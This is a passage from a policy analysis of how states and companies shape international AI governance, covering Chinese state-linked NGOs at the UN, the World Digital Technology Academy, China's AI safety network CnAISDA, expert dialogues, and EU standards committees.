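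- A current government or Party official held a leading position in it.
- It made pro-China statements at the UN.

Fifty-nine organisations qualified, and 28 of these met at least two criteria. The criteria correspond to funding, ties and agreement on the five levels of evidence, so none of them directly shows that the state decided what an organisation said.

The third criterion is the weakest, since agreement doesn't show whether an organisation is a mouthpiece or an independent sympathiser. But at most 13 of the 59 organisations can be on the list for their UN statements alone, because ICIJ found officials in leading positions at the other 46. It also found majority state funding at 10. If none of those 10 are among the 46, the maximum falls to three.

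ICIJ also collected evidence that it did not use as a criterion. Fifty-three of the organisations publicly pledge loyalty to the Communist Party. Twelve also let the Party intervene in decisions such as choosing leaders or approving large donations. The evidence of control is strongest for these 12, because their own rules give the Party the power to direct them. All mainland NGOs must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and accept official supervision, and ICIJ did not treat this requirement as a mark against any organisation.

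Viana David considers nearly all of the 106 to be GONGOs. He counts former officials as well as current ones, and he treats a commitment to the Party's leadership in an organisation's statutes as a sign of state control. That is a broad claim, given that the list includes organisations in Taiwan. The counts of 59 and nearly 106 differ mostly because they use different definitions, so anyone who quotes either number should say which definition it uses.

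CECC's staff examined the 162 written reports that NGOs submitted for China's review in January 2024, which they could do without consultative status. The staff judged 80 of the reports sympathetic to the Chinese government, either because they echoed its own report or because they left out important abuses that other sources had raised. The second criterion could also catch a group that writes only about its own speciality and has no wish to please Beijing, and the 80 include a report from the World Federation of Acupuncture-Moxibustion Societies. Viana David looked for GONGOs rather than sympathetic reports, and put the share at 36 per cent, compared with CECC's 49 per cent.

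Forty-one of the 80 sympathetic reports came from organisations in mainland China. CECC's staff found the charters of 27 of these organisations online, and 24 of the charters require loyalty to the Party. Those of the 24 with a known date are all from after 2014, so the clause seems to have become a standard condition of running an NGO in China and doesn't distinguish these organisations from others there. The United Nations Association of China includes the clause in its Chinese charter but omits it from the English one. Both versions are dated 4 July 2018, so a later update can't explain the difference.

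A note in the study's appendix comes closer than its main text to showing that a government directed an NGO. It cites a Hong Kong Free Press report that a Hong Kong government department edited a submission by a group called Halo Fund. The government admitted reviewing the document but denied contributing anything of substance. If the report is right, this is a real case similar to that of the invented ministry official who rewrites a research centre's paper.

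NGOs under state control can also do useful work. A provincial branch of the United Front Work Department, which manages the Party's relations with outside groups, oversees the Amity Foundation, whose printing works has produced some 150 million Bibles.

### China's reply, and other countries' GONGOs

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about NGOs, but wrote that China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". Someone at the China Society for Human Rights Studies said by phone, "We are simply an academic institution." According to ICIJ, three of the society's top leaders hold positions in the Party.

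China's allies make the opposite accusation. In February 2024, 12 members of a group of states to which China belongs circulated a paper claiming that the local branches of international NGOs "serve as proxies for transnational corporations and foreign governments". The Dominican Republic rejected that description on behalf of 58 countries and the European Union. But some Western NGOs do depend heavily on public money. CARE in Britain, for example, would have come quite close to ICIJ's funding threshold if ICIJ had applied it there.

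Other governments have GONGOs at the Council. Viana David names India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran and Israel, but doesn't document these cases as he does China's. Sixteen of the 80 sympathetic reports in CECC's study came from outside China: five from Cuba, four from Iran, three each from Russia and Venezuela, and one from Egypt. CECC's staff judged these reports by their content and didn't examine who controlled the organisations that wrote them.

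The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it cannot start separating "authentic" NGOs from others, because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse. The worry about abuse is reasonable. Governments on the Committee on NGOs can already hold up an application over a mention of Taiwan, and they could misuse an official list of fake NGOs in the same way.

### How much of this reaches AI?

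There is little evidence so far that GONGOs have done much about AI at the UN. Viana David found that they were most active at the Council on development, sanctions and the rights of children and disabled people.

The clearest exception is a written statement on AI and human rights by the China Society for Human Rights Studies. The society praises a resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which China proposed and the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, and says most UN members "highly appreciated" China's role in AI governance. Also on 1 July, China's ambassador in Geneva called for more international cooperation on AI in a joint statement on women's rights, delivered to the Human Rights Council on behalf of more than 80 countries (State Council of China, 2024).

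The society's ties to the state are well documented. Its leaders have Party posts, and Viana David reports that it receives money from a foundation under the Party's Publicity Department. There is also evidence that its statement on AI agrees with the state's position, but nobody has shown that an official wrote or approved it. The heading on the UN document accurately gives the society's accreditation, as a non-governmental organisation in special consultative status, but does not mention its Party ties.

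The statement is also more about access to the technology and credit for China's diplomacy than about AI safety in the sense of testing dangerous models. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study from the University of Lodz, finds that China's statements on AI at the UN leave out surveillance, data governance and enforcement. This suggests a test for the society and others like it. If one of them raised China's use of AI for surveillance, it would be taking a real risk, and delegates would have grounds to believe it on other questions.

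China hardly needs NGOs to introduce its views on AI, because its diplomats often do so themselves. In July 2026 its ambassador spoke for 65 countries about using AI to improve accessibility, according to Business Today's *China Tells UN AI Access Should Be For All* (2026). In the same month a network for building AI capacity in developing countries opened in Geneva, with signatories from 19 countries and organisations. Its connection to China was obvious, because the president of Fudan University attended the ceremony and a senior diplomat from China's UN mission welcomed the network, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

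State-linked NGOs have access to the UN's talks on digital policy. UN DESA's *Eligible Stakeholders Encouraged to Participate in the High-level meeting* lists 136 organisations that could attend the General Assembly's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. One is the Shaanxi Patriotic Volunteer Association, whose constitution says that "loving the country requires loving the party". The list also includes Google, Meta and the Wikimedia Foundation. It doesn't show whether the association attended or had anything to say about AI.

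The same list includes the World Digital Technology Academy, which has done far more on AI than any of the human rights groups.

### The World Digital Technology Academy

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) began in Geneva in April 2023. It publishes what it calls international standards for AI security and borrows its authority from the UN.

Descriptions of WDTA's relationship with the UN have varied. The foreword to its *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) calls it an NGO "aligned with the United Nations framework", a description that requires no formal link to the UN. Five months later, Chen and Feng (2024) wrote in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu* that WDTA was established "under a United Nations framework". A press release from the Hong Kong technology park Cyberport (2025) says it was established "under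 the auspices of the United Nations", which suggests that the UN sponsored it. None of these descriptions names a UN body that founded WDTA or a decision that created it.

WDTA is connected to the UN through people who have held positions at both. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development is a group of governments that advises ECOSOC. Peter Major was the commission's vice-chair in April 2024, when China Daily's *Linking the world* (2024) also called him WDTA's founding chairman. He has since appeared as WDTA's honorary chairman. Muhammadou Kah, who chaired the commission that year, was also vice-chair of WDTA's education council. Neither man's position makes WDTA part of the UN, but a delegate who knew them from the commission might easily assume that the UN backed WDTA.

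WDTA launched its first two standards on 16 April 2024 at the UN's Geneva headquarters, in a side event during the commission's annual session. It organised the event with the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The programme, WDTA's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2024), lists the director of the American standards agency NIST and speakers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. It gives both of Major's titles. According to WDTA's concept note, one aim was to provide "inputs to the UN and its Member States" for designing AI governance.

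News coverage then presented the documents as the first international standards for generative AI. Feng's South China Morning Post article, *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*, did so and disclosed that Ant is an affiliate of the newspaper's owner, Alibaba. WDTA issued the standards itself, and a side event doesn't turn its organisers' papers into UN documents. Delegates who saw only the headline might still have thought that governments had agreed on something.

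The first standard, on testing the security of AI applications, came from a working group with co-chairs from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance branch. Its lead authors included people from Nvidia, Meta, NIST and several American universities, and its reviewers included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent and Ant. The acknowledgements show that specialists from rival companies and countries worked on the text, though they don't prove that the employers endorsed it. Ant employees wrote the second standard, on testing language models. Ant sells such models, so it has an interest in how people test them. Feng reported the authorship openly, but readers who see only the words "international standard" won't know about it.

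WDTA has its own interest, because it also certifies AI systems and trains engineers. In September 2024 it held a side event before the UN's Summit of the Future. WDTA's *Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Hungary, Gambia and the UN science commission among the organisers. One of the event's recommendations was to set rigorous international standards through programmes like WDTA's own certification scheme. Science and Technology Daily's *UN Meet Focuses on Global Digital Identity Framework* (2024) reports that the UN's resident coordinator in China spoke at the event and called for more international cooperation. His reported remarks don't mention the certification scheme, but a reader could take his presence as support for it.

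In February 2025 WDTA announced an Asia-Pacific institute at Cyberport, a company owned by the Hong Kong government. Hong Kong's technology minister spoke at the forum, which Cyberport called the "Hong Kong session" of the Paris AI summit. WDTA and the forum's two other hosts signed an agreement to cooperate on testing AI. This publicly ties WDTA to Cyberport, but the press release gives no sum of money and no sign that Hong Kong officials influence WDTA's standards.

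The public documents also omit WDTA's exact legal form, its funders and its consultative status, if it has any, though the foreword to the first standard and the later press releases call it an NGO. Its place on the list for the information society review doesn't settle these questions, since Google and the Walt Disney Company are on the list too. Its executive chairman and co-founder, Yale Li, speaks for it at most events, often beside Chinese companies. Neither this nor the Hong Kong connection is evidence that the Chinese state directs WDTA. A body that existed only to promote Beijing's position would be unlikely to invite OpenAI and Anthropic staff to co-chair its working group, although their presence doesn't show who funds WDTA.

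It's also unclear whether anyone uses the standards. In July 2025 WDTA released a fourth standard, on the security of AI agents, at an event it hosted with a UN research institute in Geneva. WDTA (2025) announced that pilot certifications were "already underway in finance and healthcare", but named no client or regulator. If a delegation cites one of these standards in a negotiation, other delegations could ask which UN decision established WDTA, who funds it and which company's staff wrote the text.

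## When scholars and commissions represent a country, whose position do they carry?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) says that it represents China abroad. But a delegate who meets its scholars at a summit can't tell whether the Chinese government agrees with what they say or would keep a promise they made.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China was not among the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) repeats several guesses about why China was not a member. Chinese ministries may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute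 and then receiving no invitation.

Three months later, an official list of side events at the Paris AI summit included the launch of "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". This was CnAISDA, which eight institutions had founded together:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, two government-backed research laboratories
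- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is the computer scientist Andrew Yao
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development)

The fullest account of China's AI safety institute is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They point out that the institute's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and ends with "research network". The order may reflect what each audience wants to hear. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security,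 so a Chinese reader could expect the institute to work on cyberattacks as much as on runaway AI.

CnAISDA is more a network than an association. An attendee at the Paris summit, writing in the newsletter Geopolitechs, called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. It has no testing function of its own, whereas Britain's institute, which started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, tests new models for dangerous abilities. Some CnAISDA members test models for political content that the government dislikes, as well as for risks such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, but they were doing so before CnAISDA existed.

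### How official is it?

Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's leaders have credibly claimed the government's support, but that the exact relationship is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security research centre at Tsinghua, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that CnAISDA was "established with government support". She has been its main public spokesperson, though Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website. The site listed ten experts without saying who was in charge. They included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, and Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

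The support has since become easier to confirm. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning agency, publicly confirmed the support. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted a full session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The city's executive vice-mayor and the head of a centre at the planning agency spoke at the session, according to the Chinese website Secrss.

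There is good evidence of personal and institutional ties, and of support that both sides acknowledge. Funding is harder to assess because CnAISDA had no budget of its own when the AI Frontiers article appeared, and its members pay their own staff. Nobody has published an instruction from an official about what its scholars should say. There is also little sign of concealment, since CnAISDA openly says it represents its sponsor, which a front organisation would be unlikely to do.

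But the vagueness is convenient for Beijing. Foreign governments will probably read a proposal from Fu as a signal from China, and the Foreign Ministry can still say it has agreed to nothing.

### Two explanations

The Chinese government may have wanted a presence in discussions about frontier AI (the most advanced models) without accepting obligations at home. Singer and colleagues think the wish to take part in global discussions is probably the main reason it supported CnAISDA. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some observers expected an institute with power over Chinese developers, but CnAISDA got no such power. Eight months after its launch, it still had no website in Chinese, which would be odd for a body meant to influence Chinese companies.

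The other explanation is that a group of scholars who were worried about catastrophic risks persuaded the government to back them and now influence the leadership. They were certainly worried before they had that backing. In 2021 a committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao said of more powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

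During 2024 several groups of scholars also appeared to be competing to become China's institute, and rival websites claimed to represent it. In a speech at the UN that September, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which matches CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. Yet the Beijing safety institute he directs was not among CnAISDA's founders. If a ministry had designed CnAISDA as a showpiece for foreigners, it would probably have avoided this confusion.

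If the first explanation is right and the talk of catastrophe was meant only for foreigners, the Chinese version of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris should be milder than the English one. Singer and colleagues reprint both versions. Each calls for scientific agreement on "red lines" and mentions AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The English version calls for early warning "thresholds", which suggests a fixed level of danger, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. This difference is small, and smaller than the one between the names.

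A harder test is whether the scholars say anything that goes against China's interests. Warnings about extinction don't, because they blame nobody in particular. Sponsors can also tolerate a good deal of criticism, as the CIA did when the Congress for Cultural Freedom protested. The Paris document does ask for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which, if taken seriously, could restrict the Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. But in her newspaper article Fu defended such open models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful ones could be catastrophic. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find faults. She may well believe this, and Chinese developers would also want her to say it.

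The results within China have been modest. In December 2024, an industry alliance linked to CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies. CnAISDA's members reissued them in July 2025 with additions on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek, then China's best-known developer, signed the first version but not the second. Three Chinese companies also signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, but AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled them.

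The claim that the scholars influence China's leaders is based mostly on the leaders' own statements. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

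Xi's words are consistent with the scholars having persuaded him, but they could have other explanations. The expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's founders. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, Zheng later warned publicly that self-improving AI could escape control. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks that Beijing takes the risks of its models more seriously now that they are close to the best in the world, and that it wants other countries to see it as a credible leader. Arcesati doubts that Xi means what AI safety researchers mean by losing control, since Chinese officials also use "controllable" for political control and for independence from foreign technology. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)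 likewise finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

Both explanations can be partly true. The government joined discussions that had excluded it, and the scholars gained a platform for views they already held, which looks like orchestration. The scholars' concern and the state's support are well documented. It is a reasonable guess that the scholars influenced Xi, but nobody inside the Party has confirmed it yet.

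Foreign readers can easily mistake the views of Chinese scholars for those of the state. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, lists both Xi's speeches and scholars' views in one memo as promising signals "from China". The memo includes remarks that Zeng and Xue made on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. It also lists Zeng's signature on a call to pause large AI experiments, but Zeng signed for himself, and no Chinese ministry has proposed such a pause.

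### Contacts with other institutes

CnAISDA has met many foreign officials but has less joint work to show. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening meeting during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a way of grading how well developers manage safety. In its account, the institute promises more exchanges with foreign institutes, with CnAISDA "representing China", but mentions no agreement or joint test with any of them.

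The co-hosts included the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank within the state's foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to explain China to foreigners. The academy's role suggests that someone involved saw the evening partly as public relations, though it doesn't make Yao's test results less reliable.

Contacts with individual members have gone further. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Shanghai laboratory used the British institute's testing software in its own study of frontier risks. Cooperation with Americans is harder because in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to it. Talking is still legal, but careful lawyers may advise against it. The network of institutes carried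 on without CnAISDA. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources named nine people in a photograph of the network's representatives in Vancouver, none of them from a CnAISDA member.

CnAISDA is also only one of several ways for Beijing to express its views. WAICO was founded two days before the closed-door evening, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN. WAICO's founders can negotiate as governments, while CnAISDA can reach British and American experts whose governments have not joined WAICO.

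At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, scholars served in a more official capacity. Liang Zheng, a vice-dean at Tsinghua, was "the Chinese expert" in one of the working groups and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The account lists China's science ministry as its source, and a colleague of Liang's travelled as part of the government delegation. NDTV had reported that three scholars from CCID would also take part in discussions. Other delegates therefore had good reason to treat Liang's suggestions as compatible with Chinese policy.

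His recommendations are not public. But *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that the declaration left out frontier AI altogether. If the scholars were using their official role to press for controls on dangerous models, the final text does not reflect it. China also kept a lower profile than it had in Paris, which IAPS suggests may be because of the Chinese New Year holiday.

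Other Chinese bodies have less revealing names. The World Internet Conference has its headquarters in Beijing, calls itself an international organisation and counts China's national computer emergency centre among its founders. It planned annual reports on frontier AI safety, with the first findings due at its 2026 summit (World Internet Conference, 2026). For an earlier safety report, it brought in foreign think tanks and experts. A delegate who sees such a report cited in a footnote could easily mistake it for the work of a UN agency, even though the organisation is open about being based in Beijing.

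Sixteen Chinese learned societies issued a joint position on AI governance in April 2026. They opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Chinese diplomats use both phrases to describe American policy. The societies all belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, which had just announced a boycott of a leading AI conference for barring some Chinese scholars under American sanctions. The exclusion gave the societies' members their own grievance, so the shared phrases don't prove that a diplomat wrote the text.

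### Who pays for the expert dialogues?

Several of the same scholars take part in track 2 dialogues, talks between experts from different countries who have no official negotiating role. The Pugwash conferences are the classic example. The best-known dialogues on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao, Bengio, the Tsinghua professor Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell started in October 2023. Scientists have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and each meeting has produced a public statement.

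Western donors pay for at least part of the dialogues, which are run by an American non-profit, the Safe AI Forum. The forum began as a project of the AI safety research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, with FAR.AI's chief executive on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513 for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

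Chinese institutions have helped host IDAIS meetings. BAAI was the partner for the Beijing meeting in March 2024. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was the partner in 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. BAAI later joined CnAISDA, and the Qi Zhi Institute was already a member when it hosted. The published grants don't show what the hosts contributed.

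Open Philanthropy funds work on advanced AI risk, among other areas, and naturally supports people who share its concern. A suspicious official in Beijing could therefore reverse the usual accusation and say that IDAIS brings an American donor's worries into China. But Yao and Bengio have scientific reputations that don't depend on the Safe AI Forum, and the grants are public. The donors have probably enabled like-minded scientists to meet more often, much as an orchestrating government would.

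The line between experts and officials is not very strict. The 24 people who signed the Beijing statement included Fu Ying, Xue Lan and British government officials, according to AI Safety in China. On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. The organisers would want to report a warm reception, and officials often express enthusiasm out of politeness, without intending to act.

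In July and October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met secretly in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and state-backed Chinese institutions to discuss the dangers of AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* recounts that the public learned of the meetings only in January 2024, through newspaper reports. The participants presumably knew who the others worked for. But because the meetings were secret, outsiders who later heard these companies and experts speak in public did not know they had already compared views.

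Private talks also protect the participants. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that experts need places where they can disagree without risking their travel rights or their employers' reputations. Xiao is deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, which takes part in such talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single meeting in May 2024. Xiao writes that the experts have already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles are political.

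### Tracing the wording

Officials rarely say where they found a phrase, but the dates of the texts can rule out some sources. China's Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before CnAISDA and the first IDAIS red lines existed, so neither could have been the source of its wording.

| Wording | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | CnAISDA's Paris document, February 2025; chair's statement of the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
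| "Red lines", and catastrophic or existential risks | IDAIS statement from Beijing, March 2024 | CnAISDA's Paris document, February 2025 |
| AI safety as a "global public good" | Paper by several Chinese institutions, July 2024 | IDAIS statement from Venice, September 2024 |
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Joint position of Biden and Xi, November 2024 |

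CnAISDA's document seems to draw on two sources. The passage on terrorists follows the government's own language, so its reappearance in the 2026 chair's statement doesn't show that CnAISDA influenced anyone. The passage on red lines is much closer to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Yao, Xue and Fu all signed that statement and helped build CnAISDA, so they could have brought the idea with them. This is the clearest sign that language from an expert dialogue entered a text with official Chinese backing, although CnAISDA's text is not a government commitment.

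Ideas may also have travelled from China to the West. Xue was the lead drafter of the Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good, and two months later the phrase headed the statement from Venice. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces that statement, which asks developers to prove to their own governments that their models will not cross the red lines. The phrase is common enough in economics that the Venice group could have thought of it unaided, but the overlap is still a reason for Western delegates to doubt that IDAIS only exports Western ideas to China.

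The nuclear agreement is the most important official text in the table. Fu's centre had been discussing AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, who described the talks for Brookings in April 2024, had both held senior US government posts, so each side had people who knew how to reach its government. The agreement came seven months after their account, but the talks did not necessarily lead to it.

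A simpler explanation, though, is that Beijing took the whole idea from American diplomats, as it could have done. The US government had already committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to launch. In May 2024, the month in which the two governments held their only official AI talks, an American official publicly called on China and Russia to make the same promise. The experts may have made the idea less suspicious to the Chinese side, or helped both sides agree on what "control" meant, but showing this would require a memo or a frank memoir. Nobody has records of these talks comparable to the Soviet archives Evangelista had for Pugwash.

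The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could use AI in the radar systems that warn of an attack without breaking the promise.

### A Dutch commission and state-funded campaigners

European governments also work through expert bodies. At the first REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, the Dutch government announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank that also does research for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, runs its secretariat. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chairs the commission, which published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

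The commission is open about its Dutch origin, as CnAISDA is about its Chinese support. But the name "Global Commission" does not mention the Netherlands, so a casual reader would learn more from the Chinese body's name. The commission is more independent, because its members come from many countries and do not depend on the Dutch government for their careers, whereas most of CnAISDA's scholars work for institutions that the Chinese state funds or supervises. The commission's members can also disown the Dutch position in public without much risk.

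The Dutch government still had some influence. It decided that the commission should exist and helped set its subject, and a secretariat that drafts a report has considerable power over busy commissioners. The list of commissioners would not show whether a Dutch official had suggested changes to the draft, though there is no evidence that this happened. Similarly, the absence of a published instruction to CnAISDA does not prove that officials gave none, and leaks are less likely there.

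CnAISDA's scholars say they represent China, which may lead listeners to give their remarks too much official weight. Because the commissioners claim to speak only for themselves, listeners may forget that one government started the project. In both cases, a delegate could sensibly ask who chose the members and which officials saw the text before publication.

Germany's Foreign Office funded the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scholars from several countries. The panel, which a Berlin institute coordinated from 2017, contributed to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It acknowledged the funding and said that it did not speak for the German government.

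PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, receives much of its income from the Dutch foreign ministry and reports this in its accounts. It still pressed for a treaty banning autonomous weapons while the Dutch government was resisting a ban. That disagreement is better evidence of independence than a statement on a website, but it doesn't show whether the money affects which subjects PAX takes up or how hard it criticises the ministry on other matters. Human Rights Watch, another founder of the campaign, avoids this question by refusing all government money.

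## How do company positions become technical standards?

Standards committees also seat their experts by country. When someone speaks in the European committee that writes AI standards, the other members hear the speaker's name and country. The speaker may work for Microsoft or be a consultant with a paying client, but outsiders cannot check because neither the membership list nor the minutes are public.

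### From the AI Act to a harmonised standard

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk AI system must do. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or helps to run critical infrastructure. The risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", for example, but the Act doesn't say how much risk that is. Harmonised standards supply the detail:

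1. **Request.** On 22 May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act had become law.
2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts join it through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and write the drafts in five working groups.
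3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies publish the draft, and anyone may comment.
4. **Vote.** Each national body has a "mirror committee" of its own members, which agrees on the country's position. The national bodies then vote.
5. **Review.** Commission officials check whether the standard covers what the Act requires and whether its wording is clear enough to test a product against.
6. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

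After the last step, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains in the amended request that regulators then presume the system meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

Most companies will check their own compliance with the standards. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* points out that the Act requires an outside assessor only in very limited cases. A large AI company could therefore test its own product against a standard that its engineers helped to write.

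The EU has used harmonised standards for decades to make toys, lifts and medical devices safe. But according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, it had never before used them to certify that a product respects fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but how much bias is tolerable in a recruitment tool is partly a political question. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to answer it.

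These standards apply to high-risk systems. The most advanced general-purpose models come under the separate code of practice.

### A name and a country

Much of what outsiders know about JTC 21 comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory that draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards.

A company can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, if it pays the membership fees. Its employees can then join several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert from one company defending a comment by a colleague who represented another country. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, making very similar points.

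This matters because JTC 21 works by consensus, which in standards bodies means that nobody maintains serious opposition on an important point. Suppose 12 people from 12 countries discuss a clause, and seven of them work for one company. If the seven support the clause and the five oppose it, the chair sees a majority of countries in favour. But if the five all have different employers, only one employer supports the clause and five oppose it. As with astroturfing, participants overestimate how many separate parties hold a view. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since each of the seven really was appointed by a different national body.

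It is harder to tell whose interests consultants represent than it is for employees, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. A consultant who did this without telling the other members would be an unattributed intermediary who also spoke as a country's representative. However, the sources are anonymous and the study names no client or contract, so this remains an allegation.

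The committee's confidentiality rules make such claims difficult to check. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a code of conduct under which participants commit to revealing "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the European Commission gave to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, applies only when people use information they received in the committee that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. An expert may name her own employer, but she may not tell a journalist which Microsoft engineer opposed a clause without consent.

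The difference matters little to outsiders, because the minutes are confidential too. Some members also seem to read the rules more strictly than the wording requires. One told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee." Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which JTC 21's inclusiveness group publishes to keep outsiders informed, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential.

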